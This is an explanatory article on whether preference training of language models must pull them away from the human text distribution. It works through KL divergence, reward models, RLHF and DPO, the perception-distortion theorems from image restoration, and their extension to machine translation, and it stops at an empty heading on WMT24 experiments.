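# The tradeoff between matching human text and maximizing judged preference in language models

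## What it means to match human text and to be preferred

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers usually build one in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, most of which people wrote. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, partly by adjusting it until judges, who may be people or other language models, prefer its responses to the alternatives. Pretraining therefore pushes a model toward writing as people do, while preference training pushes it toward writing what a judge would pick. Researchers disagree about whether preference training has to make a model worse at matching human text.

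### Replies as a probability distribution

Formally, a language model is a probability distribution over strings of symbols, as Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) define it in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every possible response y, and these probabilities sum to one. It produces a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and appends it to the response. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can yield different responses. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

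If a thousand people answer the same question, some answers come up often and others rarely. These frequencies also form a distribution, called the human text distribution for that prompt. As an example with invented figures, suppose that only four replies exist to the prompt "What should I do on a rainy Sunday?"

| Reply | Share of people who give it | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a film | 0.40 | 1 |
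| Stay in bed | 0.30 | 0 |
| Bake bread | 0.20 | 2 |
| Clean the oven | 0.10 | −1 |

How often people write a reply is separate from how highly a judge rates it. In this example, the most common reply is the film, but the judge rates bread highest.

### Measuring distance and spread

Now suppose a model leans toward the judge's favourite, suggesting the film with probability 0.2, bed with 0.1, bread with 0.6 and the oven with 0.1. There are several ways to measure how far this model's distribution is from people's.

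Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a countable list of outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences, as Gibbs and Su (2002) set out in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*. For the leaning model, the distance is half of 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0, or 0.4. If an observer sees one reply that is equally likely to have come from a person or the model, the best possible guess about its origin is then right 70% of the time, compared with 50% at distance zero.

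The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares probabilities by their ratio:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

KL divergence is the average of the log ratio over replies drawn from P, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is 0.39 nats from people to the leaning model and 0.41 nats from the model to people. This difference between the two directions is one reason Gibbs and Su do not count KL divergence as a true metric.

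The two directions nearly agree here, but one can be infinite while the other is small. This would happen with a model that copies people except that it never mentions the oven, and shares out the missing probability in proportion among the other three replies. The forward direction, KL(human‖model), is large when a model misses things that people write, and it is infinite for this model because people sometimes write a reply that the model cannot produce. The reverse direction, KL(model‖human), is large when a model writes things that people hardly ever write. This model writes only replies that people also write, so its reverse KL is only 0.11 nats.

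Entropy measures the spread of a single distribution:

H(P) = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Entropy is zero when one reply is certain and highest when all replies are equally likely. The human replies have an entropy of 1.28 nats, the same as about 3.6 equally likely replies. The leaning model's replies have an entropy of 1.09 nats, the same as about 3.0 equally likely replies.

Output diversity, a looser notion, is how much independent responses to the same prompt differ. Two random people would give different replies to the rainy-Sunday question 70% of the time, and two draws from the leaning model would differ 58% of the time. For longer texts, counting differences in wording is not enough. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked a preference-trained model for many two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative.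 The wording varied, but the model often used the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship.

### Why pretraining aims at the human distribution

During pretraining the model reads real text and, at each position, assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The cross-entropy loss is the average of the negative logarithm of those probabilities, and training adjusts the model to make it smaller. If P is the distribution that produced the text and Q is the model, the loss splits into two parts:

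cross-entropy = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

The model can't change the first part, so lowering the loss means lowering the forward KL divergence. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's next-word probabilities equal the true ones in the corpus, which *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states as a proposition. *Scaling Efficient LLMs* (2024) describes the same target as the probabilities with which people would predict the next word. In the rainy-Sunday example, the loss doesn't depend on the judge's scores, and it is 1.28 nats for a perfect copy of people and 1.67 for the leaning model.

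Real models do not reach the minimum, but the size of the gap is uncertain because nobody knows the exact entropy of human text. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses the lowest loss among many models as an upper bound on that entropy, which is roughly 0.71 bits per byte of text (a bit is the unit when logarithms have base two).

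Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove that when a model with the usual output layer is at a stationary point of the loss, its average next-token entropy on the training data equals the loss. The model's entropy therefore exceeds that of the data by exactly the remaining KL divergence. A pretrained model that fails to match human text is thus more varied than that text on average, so pretraining is an unlikely source of narrow output.

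Tan and colleagues review experiments which found that text quality rises with the text's probability under a model of human writing until the text is about as predictable as ordinary human writing, and then falls. Before these experiments, researchers had long had reason to think that matching human text and pleasing readers were the same goal. As Tan and colleagues describe the reasoning, more probable text should be more human-like, so readers should judge it to be better.

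### From a judge's choices to a reward

Unlike a text corpus, preference data consist of records that each hold a prompt, two candidate responses and a label for the one the judge preferred. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, point out that ordinary training uses samples from the distribution one wants to learn, whereas the candidates in preference data come from competing models, or often from the same model sampled twice. The judge's choice between two responses provides no information about how many people would have written either one.

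Developers usually convert these choices into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Bread, with a score of 2, beats the film, with a score of 1, in 73% of comparisons, and it beats the oven in 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these percentages. To apply the formula to new text, developers train a reward model, which is typically a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number. They choose its parameters to make the judge's recorded choices as probable as possible.

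The Bradley–Terry formula is convenient, but real judges' preferences may not fit it. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C about 78% of the time, as Zhang and Ranganath calculate. Real judges can prefer A to C at a different rate, or even prefer C to A more often than not, which would make their preferences circular.

Win rate is the share of comparisons with a stated opponent that a model's responses win, with ties counting half. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) notes that estimating it from pairwise data does not require the Bradley–Terry assumption. Zhang and Ranganath prove that win rate, up to an increasing rescaling of the preference probabilities, is the only evaluation that respects both the judge's choices and how often the models produce each response. A win rate means little without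 a named opponent, which might be people, an older model or the same model before preference training.

### How developers train for preference

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard methods.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training on prompts paired with good responses, using the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. The model learns to answer the prompt instead of merely continuing it, and to answer in the manner of whoever wrote the examples.

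Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the fine-tuned model. The model generates responses, a reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the recorded pairs to widen the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, each measured relative to its probability under the starting model.

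Best-of-n selection draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model. If the model copies people perfectly in the rainy-Sunday example, the system returns the bread reply 59% of the time when it draws four replies and 97% of the time when it draws sixteen.

RLHF and DPO share a formal target, the KL-regularized objective. The developer looks for the model π that maximizes

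E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, which is typically the supervised fine-tuned model (*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The smaller β is, the further the model can move from π_ref to increase reward. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose values between 0.01 and 0.1. The objective's exact solution reweights the reference probabilities by an exponential function of the reward.

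The penalty uses reverse KL divergence, whereas pretraining uses forward KL. A model can stop producing a rare reply while barely increasing the reverse KL, as in the example of the missing oven. Lambert lists several recent models whose developers removed the penalty when training them to reason at length on problems with checkable answers.

### What stands in for human text

The penalty keeps the model near the reference model, and how closely that model matches human writing depends on how its developers made it. Almost every measurement in this field has the same problem. Most prompts have few or no human answers, so researchers compare trained models with a substitute for the human distribution.

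A corpus of web pages records what people write in general, but little of it is written in reply to requests. Slocum and colleagues note that language models now generate a significant part of online content.

A base model, which has had only pretraining, can assign a probability to any text, but it continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then continued with executive orders, gambling law and calendar facts, like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, which has had full post-training, answered in two tidy sentences, whereas a person asked the question would probably have said "Bush".

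A supervised fine-tuned model answers prompts, but people may not have written the answers it learned from. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 learned from about ten thousand examples, most of them human-written. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of which came from other language models such as GPT-4o. Measuring how far another model is from one trained this way mainly measures its distance from text that earlier models generated.

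### Copying people and taking the top score

The rainy-Sunday example shows what results when a developer pursues only one of the two aims. The last row describes a model that always gives the highest-scoring reply.

| Model | Average score | Win rate against people | Entropy (nats) | Total variation from people | KL(human‖model) | KL(model‖human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies people | 0.7 | 50% | 1.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
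| Leans toward bread | 1.3 | 62% | 1.09 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Always says bread | 2.0 | 75% | 0 | 0.8 | infinite | 1.61 |

The copying model wins exactly half its comparisons with people under any judge, because its replies and theirs come from the same distribution. A model that always suggests bread wins three comparisons in four, but it gives everyone the same suggestion, which only a fifth of people would have made.

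A model can also narrow its answers to the most common ones. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the votes. A model that names the first policy 99% of the time agrees with the majority but misrepresents the population, since 45% of the votes went to other policies.

So far, matching people has meant matching them on one prompt. Conditional match requires the model's replies to every prompt to have the same frequencies as people's replies to that prompt. Marginal match is weaker because it requires only that the model's replies, pooled over all prompts, have the same distribution as human text.

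A model can match human text marginally and still have no diversity at all on any single prompt. Suppose users phrase the rainy-Sunday question in ten equally common ways, and people give the same mix of replies to each. A model could answer four of the phrasings with the film every time, three with bed, two with bread and one with the oven. Its pooled replies would match the human ones perfectly, so no observer who saw only the replies could tell them apart, but anyone who repeated a question would get the same reply every time. Conditional match does imply marginal match, as long as the prompts are the same. A claim that a model "matches human text" can therefore be true in the marginal sense and badly wrong in the conditional sense.

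Researchers disagree about whether raising judged preference necessarily takes a model away from human text, and if so, in which of these senses. Some argue from information theory that it does, because a theorem about restoring damaged images proves a tradeoff that carries over to text. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL-regularized objective, which they say specifies a narrow range of outputs even when training works perfectly. Others attribute the shift to judges, whose tastes, such as a preference for long and heavily formatted answers, differ from the habits of human writers. Still others don't consider the shift a problem, because people who consult an assistant want something better than a typical human reply, and a model provides it by leaving the human distribution.

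## The case that a tradeoff is proved, first made for images

Engineers who compress or repair pictures have long noticed that the most accurate algorithms tend to produce blurry results, while those that produce sharp, natural-looking results tend to add details that weren't in the original. The argument that information theory proves a tradeoff for text starts from theorems about this problem. The theorems concern how far a system's output is from a particular original and how closely its outputs as a whole resemble real data. They extend an older theory of compression that covers only errors and bits.

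### Shannon's rate-distortion function

In the 1950s Claude Shannon asked how few bits a sender must transmit if the receiver will tolerate some errors. Let X be a piece of data, such as a coin toss or an image, and let X̂ be the receiver's reconstruction of it. A distortion measure Δ(x, x̂) gives the size of the error and equals zero for a perfect copy. The rate-distortion function is

R(D) = min I(X; X̂) subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

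The minimum is over every rule, random or not, that turns originals into reconstructions with an average error of at most D. The mutual information I(X; X̂) is the number of bits by which seeing the reconstruction reduces uncertainty about the original. For long runs of independent data, no code that meets this error limit can use fewer than R(D) bits per item, and good codes come arbitrarily close.

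For a fair coin, suppose the distortion D is the share of tosses that the receiver records wrongly. Then R(D) = 1 − H_b(D), where H_b(D) is the entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability D. A perfect record requires one bit per toss, and a record with 10% errors requires 0.53 bits. A record with 50% errors needs no bits, because the receiver can guess.

Now suppose a coin lands heads only 10% of the time. A perfect record takes 0.47 bits per toss, but a record with 10% errors needs no bits, because the receiver can write down tails every time. No record made without information has fewer errors. A long row of nothing but tails is easy to tell apart from real tosses of this coin, but the rate-distortion function doesn't measure that difference.

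### Accuracy and realism in image restoration

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, studied the same problem in image restoration. Noise, blur or shrinking turns an original image X into a damaged image Y. An algorithm receives only Y and outputs a restored image X̂. The algorithm's distortion is the average of Δ(X, X̂), as in Shannon's theory. Its perception measure is d(p_X, p_X̂), a divergence between the distribution of real images and that of restored images, pooled over all damaged images. If the divergence is total variation, it determines how often the best possible observer can tell a restored image from a real one, by the same rule as in the rainy-Sunday example.

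Realism alone is easy to achieve. Hamdi and Gündüz (2026) point out in *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* that a system can ignore its input and return a random picture from a database of high-quality ones. The result looks natural but usually has nothing to do with the original.

Optimizing for accuracy alone produces unnatural images, and how they look depends on the error measure. With squared error, the most accurate restoration is the average of all the originals that could have produced Y, weighted by their probabilities. Averaging several sharp images produces a blur. If a restoration counts as right only when it equals the original exactly, the most accurate restoration is the single most probable original. This avoids averaging but can produce too many blank images. Blau and Michaeli added noise to pictures made of 100 small tiles, each either a handwritten digit or blank.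 As the noise increased, more of the restored tiles came out blank. Blank was often the most probable original because one tile in eleven was blank, while any particular digit image had a chance of only 1 in 59,400.

Researchers usually took such failures to mean that they needed a better distortion measure. Blau and Michaeli set out to prove that no distortion measure would solve the problem.

### The perception-distortion function

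They defined the perception-distortion function as the best realism that any restoration rule can reach with an average error of at most D:

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂) subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Lower values mean better realism. The function never increases as D grows, because loosening the limit on error adds rules to choose from without removing any.

The function is also convex if the divergence is convex in its second argument, as KL divergence and total variation are. Tossing a fair coin for each image to choose between the best rule at one error level and the best rule at another gives an average error halfway between the two levels. The pooled outputs are an even mixture of the two rules' outputs, and a convex divergence assigns a mixture no more than the average of its values for the two parts. Realism at the halfway point is therefore at least as good as the average of the two ends.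 A falling convex curve is steepest on the left, so an algorithm near the lowest possible error can gain a lot of realism with a little extra error. Near perfect realism, the same gain adds the most error.

Blau and Michaeli prove that P(D) never increases for any distortion measure, and conclude that the tradeoff exists for all of them. But a constant function never increases either, so this theorem alone does not establish a conflict between accuracy and realism. They need their results about the most accurate restoration rules to establish that.

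### Which distortion measures escape

A distortion measure can avoid the tradeoff in a specific setting. Suppose each original is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the damage adds normally distributed noise with variance 1, and an output counts as correct only if it equals the original exactly. The most accurate rule outputs +1 when the damaged value is positive and −1 when it is negative. Each output occurs half the time, so the outputs have the same distribution as the originals. But if even 1% of the originals are 0, the most accurate rule still never outputs 0, so the distributions differ.

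Blau and Michaeli's first theorem shows that this fragility is general. It applies whenever the damage destroys information and only one restoration rule achieves the lowest average error. An arbitrarily small change to the distribution of originals and damaged images can then make the most accurate rule's outputs differ in distribution from the originals.

The proof starts from the fact that the most accurate answer to a damaged image depends only on which originals could have produced it and with what probabilities, not on how common the damaged image is. If some damaged images become slightly more common, the optimal rule therefore stays the same, but the mix of its outputs changes, and so does the mix of originals. The two mixes can stay equal through every such change only if, for each damaged image, the rule's outputs have the same distribution as the originals that could have produced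 it. The rule must therefore choose at random among several candidates. But a rule with the lowest possible error can randomize only among candidates that tie for the lowest expected error, and always picking one of them would be just as accurate. This contradicts the assumption that there is only one optimal rule.

The tradeoff can therefore disappear when several rules tie for the lowest error. Their second theorem, which covers this case, proves only that at least one of the tied rules fails to match the originals. Another may match them perfectly. For example, a receiver who must guess a fair coin toss without any information is wrong half the time whether the guess is always heads, always tails or random. Random guesses look exactly like real tosses, so realism does not increase the error here, although minimizing error does not favor random guessing either.

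### Why perfect realism at most doubles squared error

There is a simple upper limit on how much requiring realism can increase squared error. Suppose again that the original is +1 or −1 with equal chance, but the receiver has no information about which. The table compares four ways to answer, using the Wasserstein-2 distance to measure realism. This distance is the square root of the smallest average squared distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

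| Receiver's answer | Average squared error | Distance from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +0.5 or −0.5 at random | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| +1 or −1 at random | 2 | 0 |
| Always +1 | 2 | 1.41 |

Answering 0 gives the lowest average squared error, but the source never produces a 0. Answering +1 or −1 at random is perfectly realistic, but it is off by two half the time. The squared error is then four, so the average is two. Always answering +1 has the same average error and is much less realistic.

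The same calculation works for any source. Given a damaged image, the receiver can draw an answer at random from the originals that could have produced it, in proportion to their probabilities. Statisticians call this posterior sampling. The original and the answer are two independent draws from one distribution, so their average squared difference is the sum of their variances, or twice the variance of that distribution. The most accurate answer is the mean, and its error is the variance alone. Posterior sampling therefore has exactly twice the lowest possible squared error, and its pooled outputs have the same distribution as real images. Blau and Michaeli conclude that perfect realism never requires more than doubling that minimum error.

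Matching the source perfectly can add much less error than posterior sampling does. Suppose the original is a number from a bell curve with variance one, and the damage adds independent noise with the same variance. The most accurate rule halves the damaged value, for an error of 0.5, but its outputs have a variance of only 0.5. If the receiver divides by √2 instead, the variance returns to one and the pooled outputs match the source perfectly. The error is then 0.59, compared with 1 for posterior sampling.

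This lower-error rule involves no randomness, so it always gives the same answer for the same damaged value. It achieves a marginal match with no variety for any single input, like the model that answered each phrasing of the rainy-Sunday question in one fixed way. Posterior sampling achieves a conditional match, but with more error.

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the whole curve between the two extremes for squared error and the Wasserstein-2 distance. In the notation of *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026), it is

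D(P) = D\* + (max{P\* − P, 0})²

D\* is the lowest possible error, and P\* is the distance between real data and the outputs of the most accurate rule. The curve is quadratic for any data distribution. In the hidden-sign example, D\* and P\* both equal 1, so moving halfway to perfect realism raises the error from 1 to 1.25, and moving the rest of the way raises it to 2.

Real algorithms show a similar pattern. Blau and Michaeli used six distortion measures to compare 16 algorithms that enlarge images fourfold. No algorithm combined very low distortion with very good realism. The most natural-looking results had nearly √2 times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate ones, or nearly twice the squared error. The realism scores came from an automatic measure of image quality rather than the divergence in the theorems, so the results are suggestive but don't test the theorems directly.

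### Adding a limit on bits

In restoration, the damage determines how much the receiver knows. In compression, the sender chooses what to transmit. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, therefore added a realism requirement to Shannon's function:

R(D, P) = min I(X; X̂) subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

This rate-distortion-perception function never increases when either limit loosens, and it is convex if the divergence is convex in its second argument. Blau and Michaeli also prove that requiring perfect realism raises the required rate at some error level. The proof assumes that if the receiver had to give the same answer every time, some of the source's values would be worse answers than others.

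For a coin that lands heads with probability p, at most one half, they solved the function exactly. Errors are the share of wrong tosses, and P limits the total variation distance, which for a coin is the difference between the true and the recorded frequency of heads. Write q for 1 − p and H_t(a, b) for the entropy of three outcomes with probabilities a, b and 1 − a − b. When P is at most p, the required rate is

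- H_b(p) − H_b(D), as in Shannon's theory, if D is below P / (1 − 2(p − P))
- 2H_b(p) + H_b(p − P) − H_t((D − P)/2, p) − H_t((D + P)/2, q) for larger D, until the rate reaches zero
- zero from D = 2pq − (q − p)P upward.

For the coin with 10% heads, the formula gives these rates in bits per toss:

| Errors allowed | No realism required | Frequency of heads within 5 points | Exact frequency of heads |
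|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 5% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 14% | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 18% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A receiver with no information can still produce realistic tosses by flipping a coin with the same bias. Those tosses will be wrong 18% of the time, compared with 10% for always answering tails. The gap narrows as the rate rises, and it disappears when there are no errors, because a perfect copy is automatically realistic. With a fair coin, the formula gives no gap at any rate, because heads and tails are equally good constant answers and so the condition for a tradeoff isn't met.

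Exact solutions like this are rare. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Stavrou, Serra and Kountouris, 2026) surveys numerical methods for sources with finitely many values. One approach alternates between improving the rule that produces reconstructions and updating the distribution of its outputs, and converges to a point on the rate-distortion-perception function.

### Realism of symbols, sequences and messages

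Blau and Michaeli show that requiring perfect realism at most doubles the lowest squared error achievable at a given bit rate. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *On Perceptual Lossy Compression*, prove that it exactly doubles this error. They also prove that an encoder designed only for low squared error remains optimal, so only the decoder has to change.

According to a formula in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026), perfect realism increases error much less when the data follows a bell curve. With a variance of one and one bit per number, the lowest possible error is 0.25, and perfect realism raises it by 7%, to 0.268.

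Both results are correct because they require different things to look real. The 7% applies when each number, taken separately, must have the right distribution, and the doubling applies when whole sequences must be indistinguishable from real ones. At one bit per number, a message about n numbers can take only 2ⁿ values, so a decoder that doesn't use randomness can output only 2ⁿ sequences. Each position can still have the right distribution, but an observer who compared enough whole sequences would notice the repetition. To avoid this, the decoder has to add its own randomness, which adds error.

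Sender and receiver can avoid part of the extra error that realism requires if they share a list of random numbers before the data arrive. *An Introduction to Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen, 2026) illustrates this with a random point on a circle of radius one and a one-bit message that identifies which half of the circle contains the point. The receiver's most accurate guess lies inside the circle, 2/π from the center, and has a squared error of about 0.59. It never looks real, because real points lie on the circle. Drawing a random point from the correct half gives perfect realism but doubles the error to 1.19. If a shared random bit determines each time whether the message divides the circle into left and right or into top and bottom, the message is still one bit long, but perfect realism has an error of only 0.85.

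Chen and Khisti report that with unlimited shared randomness, the penalty for matching whole sequences falls to the penalty for matching separate symbols. Stavrou and colleagues consider that assumption idealized, since real systems have only finite seeds or must transmit the random numbers. Without any shared randomness, squared error exactly doubles, as *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (2026) also reports.

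*Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff Based on the Conditional-Distribution Perception Measure* (Salehkalaibar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a stricter form of realism. For each encoded message, its measure compares the decoder's outputs with the originals that lead to that message, rather than pooling outputs across all messages. If the message took the place of a prompt, this would be conditional match, and the pooled measure would be marginal match. A perfect score requires posterior sampling for every message. A decoder that always gives the same output for a message can't achieve this unless only one original leads to that message.

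Under this measure, even a fair coin has a tradeoff. At 10% errors, Salehkalaibar and colleagues' formula gives a rate of 0.70 bits per toss with perfect realism, compared with 0.53 without it. To achieve perfect realism, the encoder sends a record that differs from the original in about 5% of tosses. The decoder then flips about 5% of the tosses at random to reproduce the variety of the originals, which brings the total to 10%. Without shared randomness, the stricter measure requires no more bits than pooled realism for whole sequences, both in this example and for squared error in general.

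### Realism and uncertainty

*Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) links realism in image restoration to hallucination, meaning convincing details that the original did not contain. It measures the uncertainty of the error instead of its average size. Its measure is entropy power, the variance of bell-curve noise with the same entropy. The inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem is the entropy power of the original image given the damaged one, and no algorithm's error can have lower uncertainty than that.

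Cohen and colleagues prove that perfect realism requires at least twice the inherent uncertainty. As with squared error, the reason is that the original and restored images are then independent draws from the same distribution, given the damaged image. The entropy power of the difference between two independent quantities is at least the sum of their entropy powers. For bell-curve data, the factor is exactly two. The researchers also prove that if a restoration has no systematic bias, its average squared error per dimension is at least as large as its uncertainty, so raising the minimum uncertainty also raises the minimum error.

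The doubling depends on the chosen perception measure, which requires the right variety of outputs for each damaged image. The rule that divides the damaged number by √2 has perfect pooled realism, and its output is fixed once the damaged number is known. The only uncertainty left in its error is about the original, so the error doesn't double. The doubling comes from reproducing the variety of possible originals behind each input, which pooled realism doesn't always require.

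In their experiments on enlarging images and filling in missing parts, no algorithm had both low uncertainty and high perceptual quality. Entropy is very hard to estimate for large images, so they used an upper bound calculated from the covariance of the errors. They measured perceptual quality with automatic scoring models. The results are consistent with the theorem, but they measured different quantities from the ones in it.

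### What the theorems assume

All of these theorems require an original that the receiver cannot see directly. If the receiver could recover it exactly, the result would have zero error and perfect realism, so the tradeoff exists only where damage or compression has destroyed information.

Distortion is always measured against that original, so an output that people would like better still counts as an error, and a fluent, realistic output can be badly wrong. Researchers have since extended the argument to machine translation. But a judge who picks the better of two chat replies doesn't compare either with a hidden original, so applying the theorems to preference requires a further argument.

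The theorems also define realism as a divergence between distributions, usually with all outputs pooled. In *A Synonymous Variational Perspective on the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, Liang, Niu and colleagues (2026) object that earlier work assumed this definition instead of deriving it from the aim of reconstruction. They change that aim from reproducing the original to producing any one of a set of acceptable equivalents, and a divergence term then follows mathematically.

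A different objection is that a human observer could never verify a divergence of zero. That standard corresponds to an ideal observer with an infinite stream of examples, as *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) points out. In *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*, Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025) instead consider critics who inspect single reconstructions or batches of them. They prove that the best tradeoff then doesn't require shared randomness, unless the batches are impractically large. Someone who sees only one of a system's pictures can tell if it is blurry, but not if everyone else received the same one.

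## The same argument applied to text, in machine translation

Translation is the use of language models that most resembles image restoration, because the output has to preserve the content of the input. Researchers have rated translations separately for faithfulness and readability since the 1960s, but most recent evaluations combine the two in one score. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) argue that one score cannot be enough. They extend Blau and Michaeli's theorems about images to translation and conclude that the system with the best possible accuracy will almost never produce perfectly natural text.

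### Accuracy and naturalness

Let x be a source text, yʳ a human reference translation and yᶜ the translation that a system produces. An error measure Δ(x, yʳ, yᶜ) must have a lower bound, and it must be smallest when the system's translation means the same as the reference. Accuracy is the negative of its average:

A = −E[Δ(x, yʳ, yᶜ)]

The measure does not have to use all of its inputs. BLEU and chrF use only the translation and the reference, and count the words or characters they share. Comet and MetricX are neural networks trained to predict human quality ratings, and some versions use only the source and the translation. Flamich and colleagues class all of these as accuracy metrics, though they acknowledge that the neural metrics' scores also depend on fluency.

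To define naturalness, they pool a system's translations of all source texts into one distribution, Q_y, and compare it with R_y, the distribution of a monolingual corpus in the target language:

N = −D(Q_y, R_y)

Because D is a divergence, a system is perfectly natural when the marginal distribution of its outputs matches the distribution of text in the corpus. Naturalness in this theory is a property of a whole system and is not defined for a single sentence.

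Even a perfect copy of human translators could fail this test, because human translations often contain translationese, wording that differs from original writing in the same language. The copy would match human translators on each source text, but its pooled output would match a corpus of translations rather than one of original writing.

### The accuracy-naturalness function

The accuracy-naturalness function is the best accuracy that any system can reach with naturalness of at least N:

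A(N) = max A subject to −D(Q_y, R_y) ≥ N

Theorem 3.1 states that A(N) never increases as N rises, and that it is concave if D is convex in its first argument. The proof follows the one for images.

Flamich and colleagues use the German word "Lehrerin", which means a female teacher, to show where a conflict can arise. Translating it as "teacher" loses the gender, but "female teacher" sounds odd in most English sentences. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the German sentences contain "Lehrerin" and half contain the masculine "Lehrer", and that English writers use "female teacher" in 2% of comparable sentences and "teacher" in the rest. A translation counts as wrong if it turns "Lehrerin" into "teacher" or "Lehrer" into "female teacher".

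| System | Share of "female teacher" | Errors | Total variation from English corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks every Lehrerin | 50% | 0% | 0.48 |
| Marks half of them | 25% | 25% | 0.23 |
| Marks one in 25 | 2% | 48% | 0 |
| Ignores the source and copies English frequencies | 2% | 50% | 0 |

The first three systems lie on the curve A(N) = −0.48 − N, so accuracy falls by one point for each point gained in naturalness. The last system is perfectly natural but less accurate than it could be.

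As with images, the theorem alone doesn't show that accuracy and naturalness conflict. Flamich and colleagues must also argue that the most accurate system is not already perfectly natural.

### Why the choice of corpus matters

For any metric, the pooled output of the system that maximizes it has some distribution, Q\*_y, and the system is perfectly natural only if R_y equals Q\*_y. An evaluator could make them equal by choosing Q\*_y as the corpus. In the example, "natural English" would then contain "female teacher" half the time. But for translation from Turkish, natural English would never contain the phrase, because the usual Turkish word for a teacher doesn't mark gender. Flamich and colleagues consider it absurd for the standard of natural English to depend on the source language. If evaluators choose the corpus independently, it would equal Q\*_y exactly only by an extraordinary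 coincidence.

This argument shows that the distance is almost never zero, but not how large it is. Flamich and colleagues expect a mild tradeoff between close languages such as Spanish and Catalan and a more severe one between German and Japanese. The distance also includes differences unrelated to style. Accurate translations of German news will mention Berlin more often than English news does, so an observer could tell the two apart even if every sentence read perfectly. In *Translationese-index*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that programs that classify text as translated or original can similarly rely on topic instead of style. They therefore compare different translations of the same source.

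An evaluator could reject the principle and use human translations as the standard. Flamich and colleagues extend a result by Blau and Michaeli to this case. They show that when human translators might translate the same text in more than one way, no error measure can guarantee that the system with the lowest error will still match the pooled human translations after every small change in the data.

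The argument again has an exception when systems tie on accuracy, and the exception is larger for translation than for images. If a metric gave every faithful translation the same score, a system could choose among them in whatever proportions best matched the corpus, without losing accuracy. Accuracy would then conflict with matching the corpus only where no mix of faithful translations could match it, either because the source texts differ from the corpus in subject matter or because no faithful translation sounds natural. Flamich and colleagues mention Japanese honorifics, which convey the social relation between speakers and which English can fully express only through awkward paraphrase.

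### When critics' scores measure a divergence

In practice, evaluators do not calculate a divergence. They ask critics, who may be human raters or language models, to score individual translations, and then average the scores. Flamich and colleagues connect this practice to their theory by defining a distance between two distributions Q and R:

D₁(Q, R) = E_f |E_Q[f] − E_R[f]|

Here f is the penalty that a randomly chosen critic gives to a text. D₁ averages the gap between each critic's mean penalties for the two kinds of text over all critics, whereas total variation uses only the critic who separates them best.

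If penalties are never negative and every critic gives the human corpus an average penalty of zero, the second term disappears. The average penalty on a system's translations then estimates D₁.

This condition is hard to meet because penalties that are never negative can average zero only if almost all the text in the corpus gets a penalty of zero. It fails if a rater finds fault with ordinary newspaper prose, or if a judge prefers some machine-written text to human text.

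When the condition does hold, the critics cannot detect a loss of variety. A system could repeat one flawless sentence from the corpus without penalty, so D₁ would be zero for two very different distributions. In the rainy-Sunday example, critics who object only to replies that people never give would find nothing wrong with a model that always suggests baking bread. Average fluency ratings can therefore reveal text that people would not write, but they cannot reveal that a system has lost most of the variety in human writing.

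### The experiments on WMT24

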